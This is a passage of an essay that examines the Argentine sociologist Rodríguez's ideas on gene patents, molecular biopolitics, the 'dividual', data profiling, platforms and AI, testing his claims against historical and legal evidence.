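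This is plausible as an account of motives. By 2005, US patents claimed about a fifth of human genes, according to a count by Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray. But the US patent office granted them by treating an isolated gene as a chemical compound, like a purified hormone, rather than as a program, and the view of DNA as information helped to end the practice. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, genes in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It argued that a gene cut out of its chromosome is a new molecule. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected this argument because Myriad's claims concerned naturally occurring genetic information rather than the chemistry of a particular molecule. It still allowed patents on DNA that laboratories make by copying a cell's RNA. In 2015 Australia's High Court rejected Myriad's claims to both kinds of DNA because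 it held that they were in substance claims to information.

European law allows a patent on an isolated gene, but the applicant must state the gene's function, which a count of bits leaves out. Monsanto had a European patent on a gene that lets soya survive the weedkiller glyphosate, but no patent in Argentina. It sued over soya meal that importers had shipped from Argentina to Amsterdam. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that the patent did not cover the meal, because the DNA in it no longer performed its function.

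Rodríguez also says that companies have realized that DNA does not determine everything and now patent processes, but they patented processes from the start. Stanford University obtained a patent on the basic method of recombining DNA in 1980, and the company Cetus obtained patents on PCR, the technique for copying DNA, in 1987. This also weakens his argument, because a biology less centred on genes offers little protection against companies that can own processes as well as sequences.

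### Molecular biopolitics and unattainable health

Foucault used "biopolitics" to mean governing the life of a population, through such things as birth rates and public hygiene. Rodríguez's *El renacimiento de la biopolítica* (2009) surveyed the many later uses of the idea. In his own work he took up molecular biopolitics, an idea from the British sociologist Nikolas Rose, who extended Foucault's analysis to genes, cells and drugs. As Alepuz Cintas (2026) explains Rose's argument, medicine now looks for susceptibility to disease in healthy people. Since nobody's risk is zero, nobody meets the norm, and the work of improving one's body never ends. Passerino's *Biopolítica contemporánea y tecnologías de optimización* applies this argument to women who test positive for a BRCA mutation and have their breasts removed before any cancer appears.

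*La salud inalcanzable* ("Unattainable Health"), his 2017 collection with Flavia Costa, applies the idea to everyday life, from fitness to anti-ageing creams. (The author's note to Rodríguez's *Da episteme moderna à axiomática das ciências* (2025) mistakenly lists the collection's title and subtitle as separate books.) When Varela (2018) interviewed the editors, Rodríguez said that people once saw their troubles as social problems with personal effects, but now each person must acquire all the knowledge needed to solve them alone. He said nobody can do this, partly because the norm keeps changing. His example was Argentina's obesity law, which defines an illness by body mass index. He predicted that in some years the index would change and produce new "fat people". Costa gave the example of shyness, which has become a disorder to correct.

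Something like his prediction had already happened in the United States. In 1998 US health authorities lowered the threshold for being overweight from a body mass index of about 27 to 25, which reclassified tens of millions of Americans as overweight. But body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, not a molecular measure, so Foucault could have described this shift in the norm without any genetics. The BRCA test fits the theory better, though it also shows where "nobody is normal" misleads. A woman with a harmful BRCA1 mutation has a lifetime risk of breast cancer of well over half, against about one in eight for women in general. A theory that describes both simply as "at risk" leaves out the size of the risk, which matters most to her.

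Rodríguez thinks people are more than victims of all this. Following Foucault, he told Varela that people can resist a system of power without stepping outside it, and that demanding health does not make anyone a neoliberal. For any law, he would ask who benefits, who loses and who stays outside. In the lawsuit over Myriad's patents, for example, some of the plaintiffs were women who wanted the company's test but could not get their insurance to pay for it, or who wanted a second opinion that the patents kept other laboratories from giving.

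## Data profiles, platforms and artificial intelligence

When a laboratory tests a woman's BRCA genes, it produces a long string of letters that describes her and that it can store and compare with thousands of others in her absence. Speaking to Lorca, Rodríguez distinguished four stages in such a case: the information in the molecules, the sequence that expresses it, the tissue it came from and the body. He said that data of this kind are part of us without being us. He calls a person scattered in this way a "dividual".

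He took the word from Deleuze, who used it in a short 1990 text about what he called societies of control. Foucault had described an older kind of society, which trained people inside closed institutions such as the factory and the school. Each institution identified its people by a signature and a number on a list. Deleuze thought that power was beginning to steer people continuously and outside closed institutions, and that a code was replacing the signature. He borrowed an example from his friend Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card that may not work on a given day or at certain hours. The computer checks only whether the person has permission to pass.

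Rodríguez does not think the new kind of society has simply replaced the old one. During the 2020 lockdown, he heard a schoolteacher tell her class to keep their cameras on and microphones off. It reminded him of the panopticon, the prison with a central watchtower that Foucault used as the model of discipline. When he mentioned this to his postgraduate class, a student warned him that the class could also see into his home.

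At a round table that Lago Martínez and colleagues organized in May 2025, Rodríguez said it annoys him when people call this an age of individualism. He thinks the idea of the individual is breaking down, which he considers quite different from people withdrawing into themselves. Anthropologists had already used the term "dividual" in a similar way. Marilyn Strathern, for example, applied it to Melanesian people who think of a person as made up of relations with others. Rodríguez said he was not sure whether "dividual" was a concept yet or only a word.

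The distinction is sound, but individualism may still be strong. It is a belief about how to live, and a company can split its customers into data while telling each of them to rely on nobody else. Rodríguez gave an example when Pirrotta and colleagues interviewed him in December 2025: Instagram videos in which teenagers are told to forget about school, invest their money and exercise a lot. This advice is individualist by any ordinary definition, and it reaches viewers through a system that treats them as dividuals.

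### Two profiles of one user

Social-media users edit their own profiles by choosing a photograph and listing their interests. Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that a system also edits profiles, continually assigning users some kind of identity based on what they do on the network. His 2015 article *Espetáculo do dividual* had already described both the users' and the surveillance systems' sides of profiling, using Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying as an example.

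An invented case shows how the second profile works. A woman writes on her page that she is an architect and likes jazz. She has also watched three videos about sleep, which her page doesn't mention. The platform finds 10,000 other users who watched the same three videos, and 6,000 of them later clicked on an advertisement for prams. Among all users, only 200 in 10,000 do so. The platform therefore gives her a score of 0.6, thirty times the usual 0.02, and shows her prams. A month later, students with exams start watching the same videos, and now only 3,000 in 10,000 viewers click. Her score falls to 0.3, although her own behaviour hasn't changed.

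She can rewrite her page without changing the score. If she gets the platform to delete the record of the three videos, the score goes back to 0.02, but the pattern drawn from everyone else remains, and the platform can apply it to her as soon as she watches them again. Part of what the platform "knows" about her comes from other people's data, which is why Rodríguez told Lorca that the dividual is not a duplicate of the self.

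Such guesses can be quite accurate. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers. Given the likes of one gay and one heterosexual man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups.

Rodríguez calls the use of such profiles to steer people algorithmic governmentality. The term comes from *Gobernabilidad algorítmica y perspectivas de emancipación*, in which the Belgian scholars Rouvroy and Berns adapted Foucault's "governmentality", the art of guiding how people conduct themselves. Such a system collects data in bulk, searches them for correlations, and acts on what people will probably do next. Older statistics worked with averages and fixed norms, such as the body mass index at which doctors call a person overweight.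 The normal pram score, by contrast, shifts with every click, so nobody can look it up.

Rodríguez warns that a correlation of this sort is not a cause. An advertiser selling prams can tolerate being wrong four times in ten, but mistakes matter much more when an office uses a similar score to decide on a loan or a welfare payment.

Scholars disagree about how data profiling affects people. Rouvroy and Berns think it leaves them fewer chances to become subjects, because the system works on fragments and never confronts anyone. Alvarado Pérez, Ortuño Mendieta and Martin Marbán go further in *Sobre la emergencia del cíborg* (2026), arguing that control now operates by dissolving subjects into scattered traces that need never add up to a person. In *Deseo, confesión, autodisección* (2024), Ballestrin links one type of power on the networks to this loss of subjectivity and another, which he calls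 pastoral, to an excess of it.

Rodríguez thinks that people still become subjects, but in a different way, which he calls "dividuation". The pram score supports Alvarado Pérez and colleagues, because the platform can use it whether or not the woman thinks of herself as a mother. But people notice what platforms show them and respond. Fernando Peirone, another speaker at the round table, had found that children finishing primary school in Greater Buenos Aires were looking for ways to train or confuse the algorithms. A child who does that has formed an idea of how the system classifies her, which seems to support Rodríguez's view.

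### Privacy and a state-run Google

The usual political response to profiling is to defend privacy. Rodríguez considers this a good cause and works with people who pursue it, but he told Osorio and Polo that it is "very liberal" and won't go very far. At the round table, he explained that lawmakers start from an individual with a public, a private and an intimate life, and fit data into that scheme. The pram score fits badly because it is not a secret that somebody gave away. He also worries that the law may protect something nobody wants protected. In *Capitalismo y más allá*, Rodríguez (2025) cites the Dutch media scholar José van Dijck, who observed that people had come to accept giving up their data in exchange for free services.

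The law addresses profiling more than this suggests. Argentina's data protection act of 2000 forbids courts and public bodies to judge a person's conduct solely on a computed profile of their personality, and European law also restricts automated decisions by companies. But Rodríguez is right on the narrower point that these rights belong to the person a decision affects, and give that person little say over a pattern that a company has drawn from millions of other people.

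Sometimes a computed profile even determines who is legally protected from surveillance. American law protects citizens from some kinds of surveillance that it allows against foreigners. The National Security Agency often could not tell whether a person it was watching online was a citizen, so its analysts needed only 51% confidence that a target was foreign. John Cheney-Lippold, who studies digital culture, called this "algorithmic citizenship", since a person's status could change with his or her browsing.

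The claim that people no longer care is weaker. In 2021 Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and the analytics firm Flurry found that most people refused. Many people who "accept" tracking elsewhere may never have had an easy way to refuse it.

By December 2025 Rodríguez was putting more weight on rights. He told Pirrotta and colleagues that adults should show children that such rights exist, and that privacy has to do with security, integrity and identity, even if many people no longer want to defend their intimacy. He sent his answers as WhatsApp voice messages, and called WhatsApp largely a spy program that gathers data from everything else open on the device. This overstates what the app can collect. WhatsApp encrypts the content of messages, and phones normally stop apps from reading one another's data, though its owner,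 Meta, learns a good deal about who contacts whom and when. But his suspicion has some basis, because in June 2025 researchers revealed that Meta's Facebook and Instagram apps had been secretly linking Android users to their web browsing.

He does not favour public ownership as a remedy either. He told Osorio and Polo that a state-run Google would be like swapping "a cat for a hare", a Spanish expression for a swindle. Google built its business on an existing idea, that data are there for the taking. A ministry that took over the company but kept that idea would go on extracting data from people, so a change of owner would not be enough, as with the Soviet factories.

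He underrates ownership, though. Google profiles its users largely because it sells advertising. The owner of a tax-funded search engine would not need to know who might buy a pram, but might want to know who was planning a protest, which is worse. Owners' purposes therefore greatly affect which data they collect, even if the underlying idea of data stays the same. Rodríguez has said more about what is wrong with that idea than about what should replace it.

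### Platforms and their limits

In the 2025 article, Rodríguez places the profile in a loop of data, algorithms and platforms. What people do online produces data, which algorithms turn into patterns and profiles. Platforms use these to arrange what people see and do next, which produces more data. He borrows van Dijck's image of a tree, in which cloud services such as Amazon's are the roots, social networks and app stores are the trunk, and apps such as Uber are branches. The companies that control the trunk have the most power because everything has to pass through it.

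He also adopts a definition of platforms as sites or apps that connect two or more groups of people. This definition excludes ChatGPT, whose users interact with a program. Yet he lists ChatGPT's release in 2022 as one of three events that drove the growth of platforms, along with the dot-com crash of 2000 and the pandemic. Resolving this inconsistency would require either a broader definition of platforms or a separate theory of chatbots.

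Rodríguez illustrates the platform society with a memory from the pandemic. On one of the first days when people in Buenos Aires could go out for food, he stopped in the street because the only noise was delivery riders' bicycles. He thought it was "the sound of a society".

Silvia Lago Martínez, a sociologist who coordinated the round table, warned against attributing everything to platforms. She said research is poorer when researchers assume that algorithms leave people no room to make their own meanings. She and her team had interviewed people who ran small digital businesses, whose situation could easily be blamed on platforms. Those in culture and journalism told her that work in their fields had been insecure for years, and that they had set up on their own because employers paid worse and gave them no health cover.

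Marcelo Urresti, a sociologist of culture at UBA, was even more optimistic. He said that cheap equipment lets people record music or publish texts without the studio or press they once needed, and that strangers' online tutorials teach them how. Rodríguez liked this and asked why educated people look down on tutorials, which he thought might be a form of Enlightenment.

### What artificial intelligence calculates

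Rodríguez dislikes talk of the "impact" of AI, as if AI had fallen from the sky. People already followed patterns when they chose music or formed opinions, he told Pirrotta and colleagues. AI puts those patterns into a form that a machine can process, combines far more of them than anyone could before, and speeds up the calculation. He had made a similar point to Lorca about the dating app Tinder, saying that people who meet in a bar also make certain calculations. The speed worries him because people answer one prompt after another almost without thinking, and he suspects that they are handing over some of their own intelligence.

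Rodríguez's account describes music recommendation well, but not AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that appears on the first page of his 2025 article. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of nearly all of the roughly 200 million known proteins from their amino acid sequences. Those shapes are not cultural patterns that people had been following. AI also finds order that people did not create, which his account does not allow for.

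His practical conclusion holds for the many systems that do deal with people. He argues that if engineers are calculating society, those who study society should help design the calculation and stop portraying everyone as a victim, as the television series *Black Mirror* does. He also wants citizens to learn to program, in line with Simondon's idea of technical culture. He criticizes academics who refuse to engage with AI and call this a critical attitude, which he considers disguised conservatism.

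He does not say what a sociologist would do on a design team, but one might well catch mistakes like the one Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 in a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, as a stand-in for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting for this would have raised the share of Black patients among those it picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

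Rodríguez is right that companies lead much of AI research, but he overstates their role in the opening of his article. He writes that Google indirectly won the 2024 Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry. That is fair for the half of the chemistry prize awarded for AlphaFold. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the physics prize, once worked for Google, but he won for research from the 1980s, before the company existed. Hinton also did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, although Rodríguez writes that he did.

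### An exam with ChatGPT

In the second midterm exam of their course, Rodríguez and his fellow teachers tried to pre-empt cheating by telling students to give the question to ChatGPT, copy out its answer and criticize it. The students had read texts on AI and were supposed to apply ideas from them, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. "It didn't go very well," he told the round table. He attributed this to a lack of critical attitude.

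The exam cannot show that. To criticize a fluent answer, a student has to know more about the subject than the answer contains, and students who had not mastered the readings would have failed whatever text they were given. Confirmation bias is also hard to apply here, because it describes how people reason and a single answer gives little evidence of it. If the teachers had given half the class an answer written by an anonymous person, they could have seen whether ChatGPT made a difference.

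Just before this, Urresti had proposed judging AI, in schools and beyond, by whether it gives people more autonomy. He welcomed it if it helps children to think and act for themselves, but thought they limit their own freedom if they use it to avoid work that would have formed them as critical citizens. By this test the exam was a sensible use of AI, even though it failed, because it asked students to judge the machine. The difficulty is that the same tool can give one student more autonomy but not another. Urresti said that if machines can replace human labour, people should fight over wages, working hours and a universal income rather than fight the technology.

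Rodríguez also compared the way people confide in ChatGPT with the way they talked to ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out a word and turning it into a question. If somebody typed "my mother", it might ask what the problem with her was. Some users wanted to go on talking to it. Rodríguez noted that people interact with ChatGPT in the same way, although it works completely differently.

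### Hatred before the networks

Rodríguez traces online hatred to a capitalism that has had no rival since the fall of the Berlin Wall and is no longer under pressure to share anything. He told Pirrotta and colleagues that networks amplify resentment and that filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with, confirm it, but that a bubble cannot explain where an opinion came from. In his account, progressive governments in Latin America tried to soften capitalism's effects and ended up administering poverty they had not caused, so people turned their anger on them. He finds it horrible when Argentina's president, Javier Milei, says that rights are privileges, but he thinks the claim points to something real, because many people never received the rights that others celebrated.

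At the round table, Urresti disagreed about the networks. He argued that forty years ago people had few channels and could not avoid views they disliked, whereas now each group has its own bubble and responds violently when an outsider breaks in. He thought the networks could explain new phenomena such as Catholics who hate the pope and flat-earthers with university degrees.

Rodríguez had already replied that blaming social media is like saying the Nazis rose because they were good at radio. The economist Maja Adena and colleagues found that access to radio reduced the Nazi vote before 1933, while the Weimar government controlled broadcasting, and helped the Nazis once they took it over. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there was little. So prior hatred mattered, as Rodríguez says, but so did who controlled the medium. Filter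 bubbles may likewise determine how much harm hatred does, even if they don't create it.

### Regulation, resistance and alternatives

Rodríguez separates three political tasks. Regulation is a matter for states, and he thinks they must not give it up, whatever the faults of privacy law. He praised Brazil, whose Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's network X for over a month in 2024 until it paid its fines and obeyed the court's orders. Resistance can mean a union of delivery riders or a trick for avoiding surveillance, but it needs people who agree on what they are resisting. Alternatives are technologies designed differently, such as free software, or AI that does not depend on profiling and whose workings people can inspect.

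Rodríguez gave OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as an example of a lost alternative. He said it was called "Open" because its code was open, until Bill Gates bought the company and closed the code. Gates never bought OpenAI, but Microsoft, which he co-founded, began investing in it in 2019 and held about 27% after a restructuring in October 2025. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020.

The story is partly true, since OpenAI published much of its early work and became more closed after Microsoft invested. But it had already held back its GPT-2 model in February 2019, months before that investment, citing the risk of misuse. It later reopened in part, releasing two models in August 2025 that anyone can download and run, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done in January. Urresti's suggestion at the round table, to answer the monopolies with equally powerful AI based on free software,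 was therefore less utopian than it may have sounded, although most of the groups that can afford to train such models are companies.

Rodríguez also drew a comparison with cloning. He complained that people present each new technology as a fate that will sweep everything away, and then it doesn't. Thirty years earlier, he said, the panel would have been discussing Dolly the sheep, and he asked how many cloned higher mammals there were now. "None," he answered, because cloning a complex animal is not easy. In fact there are many, including in Argentina, where breeders clone polo ponies commercially. In 2016 the player Adolfo Cambiaso won the country's leading polo tournament riding six clones of the same mare. Scientists have also cloned cattle, dogs and monkeys.

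The comparison therefore fails as he put it, because cloning turned out to be feasible. A narrower version holds, since cloning did not transform society and the feared human clones never came, partly because governments intervened. Argentina banned experiments in human cloning in March 1997, within weeks of the news about Dolly. This history supports his case for regulation better than his own version did. It is little help in predicting whether the excitement over AI will pass, because few people ever had a use for a clone, whereas hundreds of millions were using ChatGPT every week by the time he spoke. He himself had remarked that everyone asks it everything.
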